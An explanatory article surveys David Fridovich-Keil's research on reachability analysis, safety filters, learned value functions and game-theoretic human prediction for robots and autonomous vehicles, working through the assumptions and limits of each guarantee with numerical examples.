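# David Fridovich-Keil's work on games and reachability, and what it means for safe learning systems

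## What a reachability guarantee promises and what it assumes

David Fridovich-Keil is an assistant professor of aerospace engineering at the University of Texas at Austin. He joined in 2021 after a doctorate at Berkeley and a research post at Stanford. His university page, *David Fridovich-Keil*, lists his fields as optimal control, dynamic game theory, learning for control and robot safety. His published work is mostly about robots and about several agents acting at once. Language models appear in it as components. *Neurosymbolic planning using natural language communication for cooperative autonomous vehicles*, an October 2026 article he co-wrote with Bhatt and Li, describes cars that use off-the-shelf vision-language models to tell one another what they see and to decide whether to merge, wait or yield. He appears to have made no public statement on AI alignment.

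Much of his robot work starts from reachability analysis, which computes the states from which a controller can keep a system out of failure despite any disturbance within a set bound. The resulting guarantee is a theorem about a model, and it applies to the real system only as long as that system stays within the model's assumptions.

### The safety value function

The *state* of a system is the list of numbers that determines what it can do next. In his Berkeley thesis, *Practical Algorithms for Reliable Autonomy*, Fridovich-Keil (2020) describes a small quadrotor by six numbers, three for position and three for velocity. The *control* is whatever the onboard computer can choose, here pitch, roll and thrust, each within limits. A *dynamics model* is the rule that gives the next state from the present state and control. It is never exact, and this one ignores air friction and the rate at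 which the vehicle rotates. The rule therefore has another input, the *disturbance*, which stands for everything the model leaves out, and the engineer sets a limit on its size. In the thesis, the disturbance is a wind that can add at most a certain amount to the velocity in each direction. Fridovich-Keil explicitly assumes that the wind cannot twist the vehicle. The *failure set* contains the states that must never occur, such as those in which the quadrotor overlaps a wall.

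Let $h(s)$ be the margin to failure in state $s$, say the distance to the nearest wall, with negative numbers inside the failure set. Time runs in steps, and $f(s,u,d)$ is the next state under control $u$ and disturbance $d$. The safety value function is then

$$V(s)=\min\Big\{h(s),\ \max_{u}\,\min_{d}\,V\big(f(s,u,d)\big)\Big\}.$$

The value of a state is the smaller of the system's current margin and the margin it can secure from the next step on if it picks the best control and then meets the worst disturbance. The computation starts with $V=h$ everywhere and applies the right-hand side repeatedly. After ten rounds, the value at each state is the margin the system can secure over the next ten steps. Once further rounds change nothing, that margin holds for all time.

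The safe set consists of the states with $V(s)\ge 0$. At any such state, the second term in the braces is also at least zero, so some control leads to another state with $V\ge 0$ under every allowed disturbance. The same argument applies at each later state, so a system that starts in the safe set can stay in it indefinitely.

The minimum over disturbances makes this a game. One player chooses controls to make the margin large, the other chooses disturbances to make it small, and whatever one gains the other loses, which is what *zero-sum* means. By convention the second player is called nature. Nobody supposes that the wind has designs on the quadrotor. The imaginary opponent is a device for writing "for every disturbance within the bound" in a form that a computer can solve, and because its move comes after the control in the formula, any error is on the side of caution. Fridovich-Keil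 sets up the same game in continuous time, as a differential game, meaning one in which players steer a shared system continuously. Rufus Isaacs founded the theory of such games in the 1950s, and the recursion above turns into a partial differential equation that bears his name, the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation. (The thesis minimises a cost where the formula here maximises a margin, so its signs run the other way.)

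An engineer can use $V$ to build a safety filter for a machine driven by some other controller, which may be hand-tuned, learned, or a person with a joystick. At each step, the filter looks up the worst value that the proposed control could lead to. If that value is at or above zero, the filter passes the control through unchanged. Otherwise, it substitutes the control that attains the maximum in the formula. This approach is attractive because nobody has to trust, or even understand, the other controller. Safety depends instead on $V$, and so on the model and the disturbance bound used to compute it.

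A braking robot shows how much rides on the bound. It approaches a wall at 3 m/s and can brake at 2 m/s². The stopping distance is the speed squared over twice the deceleration, so with no disturbance it needs 9/4 = 2.25 m. If a disturbance (a slope, a wet floor) can take away up to 0.5 m/s² of braking, the worst case leaves 1.5 m/s² and the robot needs 3 m. If it can take away 1 m/s², the robot needs 4.5 m. With $x$ for the distance to the wall, $v$ for the speed and $b$ for the bound, the value has a closed form:

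$$V(x,v)=x-\frac{v^2}{2\,(2-b)}.$$

Suppose the engineer computes $V$ for a bound of 0.5, but the floor is bad enough to remove 1. The filter lets the robot run at full speed until 3 m from the wall, then brakes as hard as it can, and the robot hits the wall at about 1.7 m/s. The calculation was correct, but its guarantee covered only disturbances up to 0.5. Nothing in the value function shows that the bound was too low, because the bound was an input to it.

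A generous bound also restricts how fast the robot can go. With the bound set at 1, a robot moving at 3 m/s has to keep 4.5 m clear in front of it, so in a corridor 4 m long it may never reach that speed, even on a good floor. At a bound of 2, the formula gives no finite stopping distance, because the worst disturbance cancels the brakes.

### FaSTrack: a margin computed in advance

A robot moving among obstacles it has only just seen must replan about ten times a second, according to Fridovich-Keil's thesis. Planning that fast requires a crude model of the vehicle, and a real vehicle does not follow the resulting plan exactly. Engineers usually pad the obstacles by a margin that looks sufficient. FaSTrack (Fast and Safe Tracking) computes the margin instead of guessing it. Herbert, Chen and colleagues (2017) introduced the method in *FaSTrack*, with a ten-dimensional quadrotor model following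 a three-dimensional path. Chen, Herbert and colleagues (2021) give the proofs in a longer paper with the same short title, *FaSTrack*. Fridovich-Keil is not an author of either paper, but much of his early work builds on the method.

The method uses two models of one vehicle. In the running example of Chen and colleagues, the planning model is a car with three state variables (two for position, one for heading) that moves at constant speed and can turn at any rate up to a limit. The tracking model is closer to a real car. It adds speed and turn rate as state variables, for a total of five, and its controls are accelerations, so the car cannot change speed or direction instantly. Only the tracking model includes disturbances, each with a numerical bound.

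The relative state describes where the fuller car is and how it is moving as seen from the planned one. It contains all the information the method needs about tracking. Chen and colleagues define a pursuit-evasion game on this state, in which the tracking car acts to keep the distance small while the planned car and the disturbance together act to make it large. The value of the game at each relative state is the greatest distance that will ever occur under best play. Because this value measures error, lower is better. Its lowest level gives the tracking error bound, the farthest the vehicle can stray from its plan under the worst allowed disturbance.

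The computation treats the planner as trying to escape its own vehicle, which a real planner does not do. A bound that holds against the most evasive plan holds for every plan, so an engineer can compute it once, before the robot leaves the laboratory, without a map or knowledge of the route. The same computation yields a table of the best tracking control for each relative state.

As it moves, the robot senses obstacles, enlarges each by the tracking error bound, and passes the enlarged map to any fast planner, which can treat the vehicle as a point that follows the plan exactly. The robot can use any tracking controller while the error is well inside the bound, but near the edge the precomputed control takes over, acting as a safety filter that limits the gap between plan and vehicle. Sometimes the game has no finite bound because the plan can outrun the vehicle indefinitely. The engineer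 can then slow the planning model down, or accept a bound that widens with time and a guarantee that holds only over a fixed horizon.

With FaSTrack, nobody has to guess how much padding to leave around a wall, but someone still has to state how strong the wind can get. The robot must also see far enough ahead. *Planning, Fast and Slow* (Fridovich-Keil, Herbert and colleagues, 2017) sets the minimum sensing distance at the tracking error bound plus the farthest the plan could advance while a new one is being prepared.

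That paper, which they presented at a robotics conference in 2018, deals with a practical drawback of fast plans. A fast plan is hard to follow, so its error bound is large, and a robot with a large bound cannot pass through a narrow gap even if it could slow down for it. The extension gives the robot several planners with different top speeds and a "meta-planner" that builds a tree of possible routes. For each new stretch, the meta-planner tries the fastest planner first. If the enlarged obstacles block the way, it tries the next slower one, which has a smaller bound.

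For the quadrotor in the paper, switching from a slower planner to a faster one is immediately safe, because the faster planner's larger error set contains the slower planner's smaller one. (The thesis has this inclusion in both directions, but the paper's version is correct.) When switching from faster to slower, the vehicle must first shrink its error, and it may have to leave even the larger set to do so. For example, a car circling a point as tightly as its steering allows has to swing out before it can turn in closer. So Fridovich-Keil and colleagues solve a second reachability problem to find the states the vehicle might visit during the switch, and pad the obstacles by that wider set wherever the vehicle switches to a slower planner. If the route no longer fits with this padding, the meta-planner can go back up the tree and slow the robot down earlier.

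They tested this on the six-variable quadrotor model. The precomputation took 4 minutes 15 seconds, and online planning typically took well under a second. In simulation, the quadrotor flew among spherical obstacles that it could detect only within sensor range. With a standard feedback controller, it left the error bound near an obstacle and, according to the thesis, crashed. With the precomputed controller and everything else the same, it stayed inside the bound. They then flew a Crazyflie 2.0, a palm-sized quadrotor, in a room where infrared cameras measured its position about 235 times a second. It avoided the obstacles and stayed well within the bound, even when switching planners changed the bound's size.

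The simulation is more informative than the flight because it shows a competent ordinary controller failing where the computed one succeeds. The flight shows that the method runs on real hardware in real time, but it is a weak test of the bound. Still air in a laboratory is much milder than the worst-case opponent, and a vehicle that stays far inside a worst-case margin doesn't test whether that margin is large enough.

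### Staying safe and still getting there

The safety proof for the meta-planner relies on a brief remark that a simple planner can always stop or reverse if replanning goes badly. A fixed-wing aircraft can do neither, and for practical purposes neither can a car at speed. Such a vehicle can follow a collision-free plan into a dead end where every continuation ends in a crash.

Fridovich-Keil, Fisac and Tomlin (2018) take up this problem in *Safely Probabilistically Complete Real-Time Planning and Exploration in Unknown Environments* and separate two easily confused properties. A planned path is *safe* if the vehicle, even with tracking error, always stays in space already known to be free. It is *live* if the goal remains reachable by safe exploration from every point along the path. An aircraft circling in a clear patch of sky is safe, but if it cannot safely leave the circle, it will never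 reach its goal.

Their remedy is to commit only to states with a known way back. The algorithm picks random states in known free space, looks for a safe path to each from the starting point, "home", and adds those it can reach to a first graph. It then looks for a safe path from each of these states back home or on to the goal, and the vehicle may travel only to states that pass this second check. Each trip includes a state the vehicle has not visited, so it sees more of the world and the graphs can grow. The vehicle can always fall back on its old plan, which ends in a loop through home that it can fly indefinitely. From this, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues prove that the vehicle always has a safe path home or to the goal, and that it will find the goal with probability 1 if safe exploration can reach it.

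"With probability 1" holds in the limit of infinite running time, and the theorem gives no bound on how long the search takes. The condition at the end also rules out a goal behind a one-way passage unless the vehicle can see a complete safe route to it before entering. Otherwise, the vehicle would give up its way home without knowing whether it could reach the goal safely.

The proof also assumes a static environment and a sensor that makes no errors within its range, in addition to known dynamics and a bounded disturbance. The argument runs by induction, and each step relies on a path once known to be safe remaining safe. If a door closes, or the sensor wrongly marks a patch of space as free, that step fails and a safe return is no longer guaranteed. The evidence beyond the proof is one simulation, which the paper calls a proof of concept. In it, a quadrotor follows a constant-speed plan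 toward a goal straight ahead, with a narrow dead end just past the range of its sensor. A planner that treats unseen space as free would tend to fly in and crash. The paper's planner makes tight loops near home, widens them, and reaches the goal by a detour.

### What the computation costs

All of this assumes that someone can compute the value function $V$. The standard method stores $V$ on a grid, whose size grows exponentially with the number of state variables. At 100 points per variable, two variables need 10,000 points. Six need 100⁶, or 10¹², which take up four terabytes at four bytes each, and the solver has to update every entry repeatedly. The quadrotor precomputation took only minutes because its six-variable problem splits into three independent problems of two variables each, two of them identical. Many systems cannot be split this way. Chen and colleagues judge that reachability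 analysis by itself approaches real-time speed only for systems of one or two dimensions, which is why they do the computation offline. One way to avoid the grid is to train a neural network to approximate $V$, but safety then also depends on the network's errors.

Fridovich-Keil and Tomlin (2020) do without the table in *Approximate Solutions to a Class of Reachability Games*, which they presented in 2021. Their method starts from a single present state and a guess at how events will unfold. Around that guess, it replaces the dynamics with a linear approximation and each player's cost with a quadratic one, solves the simplified game exactly, takes the solution as the new guess, and repeats. It is a reachability method because each player's cost depends on the worst moment of the trajectory, such as the closest approach to another car. Most planning methods instead add up a cost over time,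 and that total can be low even when the trajectory includes a collision.

The approximate method is much faster than computing on a grid. In one example, three vehicles with five state variables each try to stay apart over the next two seconds. A grid for those fifteen variables would have 10³⁰ points. The approximate method solves the game in under a second, or in about a tenth of a second when it can start from the previous solution. In a simulated intersection, a car used the method much like a safety filter. It followed its ordinary plan until that plan brought it too close to other traffic, then switched to the method's avoidance plan, and it got through without a collision.

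The method gives up the guarantee over all strategies and all disturbances. It finds an approximate *local* Nash equilibrium, where "local" means that no player gains by making a small deviation alone, though a quite different manoeuvre might still do better, or do more harm. The result is a trajectory from one starting state, so it provides no safe set for the car to stay inside. The method models other road users as players with their own cost functions, so it does not guarantee safety against everything they might do. When the car replans every fraction of a second, each new game can have a different solution from the last, so collision avoidance "is not generally guaranteed", as Fridovich-Keil and Tomlin state.

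Local search still gives one guarantee when there is a single player and no disturbance. If a search over that player's controls finds a trajectory that avoids failure over the planning horizon, the state is safe for that long. The search can miss the best trajectory, so its only possible mistake is to call a safe state unsafe. This guarantee no longer holds when there is an opponent, because a local search over disturbances can miss the worst one, and the system may then fail from a state that looked safe.

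## Guarantees when part of the system is learned

A reachability guarantee depends on a value function, a dynamics model and a disturbance bound. Engineers now train neural networks to replace each of these, as well as to generate practice data for controllers and flag unfamiliar inputs. Some of these uses still allow a theorem to be proved, usually a weaker one, while others can be supported only by test results.

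### Control as a series of yes-or-no choices

The six-variable quadrotor took little computation to analyse because its equations split into small independent problems. If the model also includes the direction the vehicle faces, the equations no longer split, and solving them on a grid becomes infeasible. *A Classification-based Approach for Approximate Reachability* (Rubies-Royo, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2018) handles such systems without storing a value function.

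Their method applies to control-affine systems, in which each control enters the equations of motion multiplied by a factor that depends only on the state. The best setting for each control is then always one of its two limits, so the method trains small networks as classifiers to predict the better limit from the state. It works backward from the end of the planning horizon. At each time step, it samples states at random (200,000 for the quadrotor) and simulates what follows from each limit, using the classifiers already trained for later steps. The results are used to train the classifier for the current step. Separate classifiers for the disturbance learn to pick the more harmful limit. To estimate the value of a state, the engineer simulates forward from it with the finished classifiers.

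For a vehicle with four state variables, this took 30 minutes, compared with three days on a grid. For a two-variable problem, the grid was faster, taking 20 seconds compared with ten minutes.

With no disturbance, the method can err only toward caution, for the same reason as the local search described earlier. If the simulated vehicle gets through, a safe control must exist. This is still true if the engineer knows the exact worst disturbance, for example from a formula, but not if the disturbance is also learned.

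Rubies-Royo and colleagues checked this on the six-variable quadrotor, for which they could compute the exact tracking error. Classifiers trained against the exact worst disturbance overestimated that error, as the theorem guarantees. When the team trained control and disturbance together, the estimate was close to the true error but no longer reliably above it. They then flew a Crazyflie with a controller for the seven-variable model, trained against a learned disturbance. The drone stayed well within the computed error bound, though they acknowledge that this flight had no strict guarantee.

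Even in the favourable case, where the theorem places the computed set inside the true one, it guarantees only that the *ideal* controller can keep the system safe from states in the computed set. The learned controller may still fail from those states, because the disturbance that is worst for the ideal controller need not be the worst for the learned one.

### Which way the errors fall

Most later work trains a network to output the safety value itself, which makes the sign of an error matter more than its size. In the braking robot example, suppose the robot needs 3 m to stop and has 2.95 m, so the true value is −0.05 m. If the network overestimates this by 0.1 m, it outputs +0.05 m, a false "safe", and the safety filter lets the robot carry on into the wall. An underestimate of the same size would only make a safe robot brake early.

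If someone has proved that the network is never off by more than 0.1, the filter can subtract 0.1 from every reading, and any state that still comes out at zero or more is safe. This makes the safe set smaller. A state whose true value is just under 0.2 may read just under 0.1 and fail the test, so the robot may have to brake 20 cm earlier than necessary. The bound also guarantees only that a safe control exists, and the network's errors can still lead the filter to pick a different one.

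Such a bound is hard to obtain. DeepReach, the best-known method of this kind, trains without a grid or known solutions. As *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) describes it, the method samples states at random, measures how badly the network violates the Hamilton-Jacobi equation at each, and adjusts the weights to reduce the violation. A small average violation on the sampled states does not bound the worst error elsewhere.

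A learned value function can also satisfy the equation everywhere except along creases and still be wrong. Creases occur, for instance, where passing an obstacle on the left is exactly as good as passing it on the right. Random samples almost never hit them, so even perfect training on those samples can miss the error. Jang and Xiao (2026) prove in *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* that, without a disturbance, any such function lies at or above the true value, so its errors can only make unsafe states look safe.

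Their remedy is to train toward an inequality. In the recursion that defines $V$, the two sides are equal. A *subsolution* $W$ only has to stay at or below the right-hand side:

$$W(s)\ \le\ \min\Big\{h(s),\ \max_{u}\,\min_{d}\,W\big(f(s,u,d)\big)\Big\}.$$

The earlier argument for the safe set of $V$ needs only this inequality, so every state that $W$ marks as safe is safe, however inaccurate $W$ is in other respects. The argument also gives a control that keeps the system safe from each of those states. A function that is negative everywhere satisfies the inequality but marks no state as safe, so Jang and Xiao reward the network for high values and penalise it for breaking the inequality. The claimed safe set then grows towards the true one from inside. They also search for the obstacle layouts that produce the worst violations and use those layouts in further training.

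They tested one network on twelve sets of obstacle layouts for a simulated car with three state variables, and compared it with six other methods. When the number of nearby obstacles stayed within what the network was built to handle, it was the only method to pass their checks for collisions and for states wrongly labeled safe. On a ten-variable quadrotor it collided much less often than the alternatives, but it still sometimes collided. The theorem applies to the function that training aims for, and nobody has proved that the trained network meets the inequality at every state. Their version also leaves out the disturbance. *ConDR* (2026) trains toward a subsolution of the equation that includes the disturbance.

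Tonkens, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly*, instead start with a flawed learned value function and repair it. Their HJ-Patch algorithm puts the learned values on a grid and runs the reachability recursion from there. It starts with the states near the edge of the claimed safe set, lowers any value that is too high, and then checks the neighbours of the states it lowered. In a fixed environment, the number of states wrongly labelled safe cannot rise from one round to the next. The theorem does not bound how long convergence takes, but if the algorithm converges, the remaining set is the largest part of the original set in which the system can stay indefinitely, up to the resolution of the grid.

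In simulation, a wheeled robot with four state variables discovered obstacles as it drove. HJ-Patch, running on an ordinary processor, avoided collisions in 9 of 10 runs, and Tonkens and colleagues suspect a communication delay in the tenth. Recomputing the value function from scratch was too slow, and the robot crashed. It also crashed with a shortcut that treats a state as safe if each obstacle, taken alone, is avoidable. This shortcut can fail because the robot may be able to avoid either of two obstacles but not both. However the value function is repaired during driving, the robot may already be unable to avoid a collision when a new obstacle appears.

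A grid also confines HJ-Patch to systems with few variables. Neural methods can handle many more. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) reports accurate value functions on benchmarks of up to 80 dimensions, and applies the method to a racing car whose network takes more than 16,000 numbers as input. But benchmarks measure accuracy only at the states tested, and subtracting an error bound requires a bound that holds at every state.

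### Learned dynamics and safety in expectation

All of these methods take the equations of motion as given. In his thesis, Fridovich-Keil identifies the mismatch between a machine and its model as a core problem of autonomy, and handles it by assuming the worst case within a bound. The alternative is to learn the mismatch from data. In other work from his Berkeley years, he and several colleagues started with a controller based on an approximate model and used reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a numerical reward) to correct it on the real system. They proved that learning finds the right correction when the correction is linearly parameterised, meaning that it is a weighted sum of functions chosen in advance and only the weights are learned. The proof does not cover neural networks, which do not have this form.

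In *SHIELD*, which Fridovich-Keil co-wrote, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to a walking humanoid. The robot's walking controller was trained by reinforcement learning, and nobody has a usable model of it. So they model the robot as a point with a heading that moves exactly as commanded, and train a generative network on the error between the commanded and actual motion. About six minutes of walking data per controller was enough. The network outputs a probability distribution over the next error, given the last four positions and commands.

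The safety layer uses a *control barrier function*. This is a function $B$ of the state that is zero or more on the safe set, and for which some control always satisfies

$$B(s_{k+1})\ \ge\ \alpha\,B(s_k),\qquad 0<\alpha<1.$$

With α = 0.9, the robot may use up at most a tenth of its remaining margin in one step, so a margin that starts positive stays positive. The safety value function $V$ qualifies as a barrier function, since from any safe state some control keeps $V$ from falling. Although a valid $B$ is hard to find, barrier functions are popular because the filter takes little computation to run. At each step, it computes the control closest to the proposed one that meets the condition.

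An unbounded random disturbance can break this condition whatever the robot does. SHIELD therefore requires it only *in expectation*, meaning that the average of $B(s_{k+1})$ over possible disturbances must be at least $\alpha B(s_k)$. This guarantee is much weaker. For example, if the margin is 1 and the next step has a 95% chance of leaving it at 1 and a 5% chance of taking it to −1, a collision, the average is 0.9 and the condition holds for α = 0.9. A robot that takes ten such steps in a row has a 40% chance of colliding.

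To get from an average to a probability, Yang and colleagues need two more assumptions. The variance of the next margin must stay below some $\sigma^2$, and the margin must never come out more than $\delta$ below its expected value. The probability $P$ of leaving the safe set at any point in the next $K$ steps then satisfies

$$P\ \le\ e^{m/\delta}\left(\frac{\sigma^2K}{m\delta+\sigma^2K}\right)^{(m\delta+\sigma^2K)/\delta^2},\qquad m=\alpha^K B(s_0).$$

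For the gamble above, the bound is 97%, which is correct but not useful. The bound is much more informative when disturbances are small. For a margin of 1, α = 0.9, σ = 0.02 and δ = 0.1, the chance of leaving the safe set within ten steps is below 0.5%. In practice, the engineer picks an acceptable risk and solves for α.

The guarantee covers a short window, and risks add up from one window to the next. In the paper's simulations, a window of ten steps lasts a tenth of a second. If the engineer accepts a 1% risk per window, the summed bound reaches 100% after ten seconds. The true risk may be far lower, but the theorem no longer gives a useful bound on it. The guarantee also depends on the learned distribution being right, on a variance estimated from the data, and on a value of δ derived from the length of the robot's steps. The proof that the filter enforces the condition covers only one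 obstacle.

The simulations used 100 runs of 2,000 steps each among randomly placed obstacles. The share of steps that violated the safety constraint stayed well below the chosen risk level, and the robot covered more ground when allowed more risk. Measuring the share of steps is more lenient than measuring the chance of ever leaving the safe set, because a brief collision adds only a few steps to the count.

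Yang and colleagues tested SHIELD on a Unitree G1, a humanoid 1.32 m tall. With no filter, the robot strayed from its planned path and did not reliably clear the obstacles. An ordinary barrier filter, which ignores the mismatch, either let it collide or made it take almost twice as long. With SHIELD, it walked past the obstacles without touching them, and it also avoided pedestrians outdoors while a person held the joystick. The paper gives no trial counts for the robot, so these results show that the layer works on a real machine, but not how often it fails.

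### Training on a model's predictions

Engineers can also use a learned model before deployment, to generate simulated trials for training a controller. Real trials are slow and expensive, while a model can produce millions of simulated ones. Methods that combine real and simulated trials are called Dyna-style, after an architecture that Richard Sutton proposed in 1991. They aim to help the controller learn more from the same amount of real experience, but they offer no safety guarantee.

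Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2024), in *Stealing That Free Lunch*, tested that hope on a widely cited method, Model-Based Policy Optimization (MBPO). By default, 95% of the data in each MBPO training batch comes from the model. Without that data, MBPO reduces to an older algorithm, Soft Actor-Critic, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the model-generated data. The extra data helped on six tasks from the OpenAI Gym collection, where MBPO's early success had been shown. It mostly hurt performance on the DeepMind Control Suite, which has similar tasks and runs on the same physics engine. In six of fifteen tasks there, MBPO never improved on a controller with random weights, while Soft Actor-Critic learned all six. A second Dyna-style method with a quite different design failed in the same way.

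Inaccurate predictions were part of the problem. The model's error settled well below 25% of the quantity it was predicting in the Gym tasks, while it stayed above 25% in the failed tasks and above 100% in two of them, which involve a one-legged hopper. But when Barkley and Fridovich-Keil replaced the learned model with the simulator itself, making every imaginary step correct, MBPO still didn't consistently beat Soft Actor-Critic. They concluded that the performance gap was fundamental and that current techniques could not close it.

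Ten months later, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil had closed most of the gap. *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* (2025) counts seven tasks on which MBPO failed and traces the failures to two details of how it trains its model. First, the network predicts the next state and the reward together, and when the two differ greatly in scale, errors in the reward hardly affect training. In one task, where a simulated humanoid has to stand up, the model predicted rewards near zero whatever the humanoid did, so the controller could not learn which actions helped. Second, the network predicts the change in state instead of the new state, which made its predictions far more uncertain in these tasks. Rescaling the outputs and predicting the new state directly let MBPO beat Soft Actor-Critic in five of the seven tasks. Neither change was enough alone, and MBPO still failed on the hopper tasks.

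Some descendants of MBPO have a safeguard that discards or penalises predictions the model itself marks as uncertain. In the follow-up, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil ran two of these algorithms on the humanoid task, and both did no better than random until they received the same repair. This result bears directly on safety because the safeguard did not make up for a badly trained model.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

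Another safeguard is to check whether an input resembles the training data. In his thesis, Fridovich-Keil called neural perception unreliable because a tiny change to an image can produce an arbitrarily wrong label, but he set the problem aside. *SCOPED* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2025) returns to part of it with a detector built on a diffusion model. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from data, and in doing so learns the *score*, which gives the direction in which a data point would become more probable and how steeply its probability would rise.

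On average over the training distribution, the squared length of the score equals a measure of how sharply the log-probability curves. SCOPED computes the ratio of the two, which should be near 1 for familiar inputs. For a bell-shaped distribution in $d$ dimensions with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each, the ratio is $\|x\|^2/(d\sigma^2)$, where $\|x\|$ is the distance from the centre. In high dimensions, almost all samples lie in a thin shell where this ratio is close to 1. The centre has a ratio of 0 and counts as unfamiliar, even though it is the most probable point. Because the usual ratio varies between datasets, SCOPED learns how the ratios are distributed on familiar data and flags an input if its ratio would be rare there.

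SCOPED needs roughly four passes through the network, while many earlier diffusion-based detectors need hundreds or thousands. It separated every pair of datasets perfectly on robot-control data from the DeepMind suite, though Barkley and colleagues present those tests as sanity checks. For images, they report AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher alarm score than a random familiar one, so guessing scores 0.5. SCOPED averaged 0.892 over nine pairs of image collections, compared with 0.928 for the best methods. It scored 0.477, slightly worse than guessing, on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, two collections of similar small photographs.

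An engineer who deploys such a detector has to set the alarm threshold using familiar data, since the unfamiliar inputs have not happened yet. This sets the false alarm rate but doesn't limit the miss rate, which depends on which unfamiliar inputs the system encounters. An alarm is good evidence that a learned component is unreliable on the current input, but the absence of an alarm does not restore a guarantee.

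## People as strategic players and predictions that prove wrong

Reachability analysis can treat a person the way it treats wind, as a disturbance that may do anything within a bound. But people can do a great deal within that bound. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a small quadrotor that shares a room 3.66 m square with a person on foot. The quadrotor flies at up to 0.25 m/s and the person walks at about 1 m/s. From the middle of the room, the person can reach any wall within two seconds and any corner within three, so a quadrotor that must avoid everywhere the person could be has no safe space left after three seconds. Driving poses a similar problem, and Fridovich-Keil notes in his thesis that a car has almost no chance of avoiding a driver who wants to hit it.

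A robot can predict where a person will probably go and plan around that prediction, or it can treat the person as a player in a game, with their own aims, who responds to what the robot does. Fridovich-Keil has worked on both approaches. Both need a model of what the person wants, and such models are sometimes wrong.

### Estimating confidence in a prediction

Fisac and colleagues, a team that included Fridovich-Keil, start from a common model of human choice. Each action $u$ in state $x$ has a score $Q(x,u)$ for how well it serves the goal the robot attributes to the person. For someone walking to a known door, $Q$ is minus the length of the shortest route that begins with that step. The probability of an action is proportional to $e^{\beta Q}$:

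$$P(u\mid x)=\frac{e^{\beta Q(x,u)}}{\sum_{u'}e^{\beta Q(x,u')}}.$$

Every action is equally likely at β = 0, and the person almost always takes the highest-scoring action when β is large. Fisac and colleagues treat β, known in the literature as a rationality coefficient, as model confidence, meaning how closely the person's actions follow the assumed objective. A person who swerves around a coffee spill that the robot cannot see is behaving sensibly, but the robot's model is wrong because it leaves out the spill. The robot therefore keeps estimating β from what the person does.

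Suppose going straight has $Q=0$ and turning has $Q=-1$. With β fixed at 5, the probability of a turn is $e^{-5}/(1+e^{-5})=0.0067$. The robot in the experiments ignored collision risks below 0.01, so it would keep planning as if the person could not turn, however often they did.

If the robot gives equal weight to β = 0 and β = 5, it predicts a turn with probability 0.25, the average of 0.5 and 0.0067. When the person turns, Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by the probability of a turn under that value of β. This leaves almost 99% of the weight on β = 0, and the predicted chance of another turn rises to 0.49. If the person had kept walking straight instead, the predicted chance of a turn would have fallen below 0.01 after eight steps.

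After twenty straight steps, though, β = 5 has nearly all the weight, and even once the person turns, the predicted chance of another turn is only about 0.0067. The version in Fridovich-Keil's thesis therefore includes a small probability at each step that β has reset to its starting distribution, which makes old observations count for less. With a 1% chance of a reset, one turn raises the predicted chance of another to at least 0.22, however long the person has walked straight. The predictions have to run in real time, so the thesis uses only five values of β. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) addresses the problem of speed.

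The planner builds on FaSTrack. It pads the robot by its tracking error bound. For each future moment, it adds up the probability that the person will be inside the padded region, and it rejects any position where the total exceeds 1%. Because the limit applies to each moment separately, a plan with a 0.9% risk at several moments passes, even though its overall risk may exceed 1%. Fisac and colleagues accept that this tends to underestimate risk and rely on frequent replanning to correct it.

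They recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated quadrotor, which used either the adaptive method or a fixed β of 0.05 or 10. When people walked straight to a goal the robot knew, all three versions did about equally well. When people had to step around a spill missing from the robot's map, the adaptive robot generally kept farther away from them and arrived sooner than the other two. When people headed for a goal the robot didn't know about, the adaptive robot kept a similar distance but arrived several seconds sooner. The thesis also describes a test with a real Crazyflie quadrotor. With a fixed high β, the robot kept predicting that the pedestrian would walk straight through the spill, which nearly caused a collision. With the adaptive method, it made a small course correction.

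Oddly, the robot with the low fixed β was no safer than the others, possibly because each future step is an independent random choice when β is near zero. The prediction then spreads thinly around the person's current position, and steady movement in an unforeseen direction is assigned a low probability. In the two-action example, even β = 0 gives seven turns in a row a probability of only 1/128, which is below the threshold. Replanning helps because each new prediction starts from the person's current position.

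A low β is a sign that the model is misspecified, meaning its assumptions exclude what is happening. The robot can't infer from β where the spill is or which door the person is heading for. It can estimate the person's goal together with β, but only from a list of goals it already has.

### The person as a player

Fisac and colleagues also assume that the person does not react to the robot. This is reasonable for a tiny drone or, as the thesis suggests, for a pedestrian absorbed in a phone. It fails when cars merge, because the other driver's decision to make room depends on what the robot does. A prediction made before the robot starts planning cannot reflect that.

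Game theory puts both decisions into one problem. In a *general-sum* game, each player has their own cost, and the costs may conflict without being exact opposites. Two drivers at a merge both want to go first, but neither wants a crash. Say that going first costs a driver nothing and giving way costs 1, that both drivers pay 2 if both wait, and that both pay 10 if both go. If one goes and the other yields, neither gains by changing alone: the one who went would pay 2 instead of 0, and the one who yielded would pay 10 instead of 1. This makes the pair of choices a Nash equilibrium. Write $\gamma_i$ for player $i$'s strategy, $\gamma_{-i}$ for everyone else's, and $J_i$ for player $i$'s cost. The strategies marked with a star are an equilibrium if, for every player $i$ and every alternative $\gamma_i$,

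$$J_i(\gamma_i^*,\gamma_{-i}^*)\ \le\ J_i(\gamma_i,\gamma_{-i}^*).$$

The merge has a second equilibrium, in which the drivers swap roles.

When a game extends over time, its equilibria also depend on what the players can observe. In an *open-loop* game, players commit to a sequence of controls at the start, so a driver thinking of nosing into a gap must treat the other car's controls as fixed. In a *feedback* game, players choose rules that map the current state to a control, so the driver can expect the other car to brake in response. The two games can have different equilibria even if the road, cars and costs are the same.

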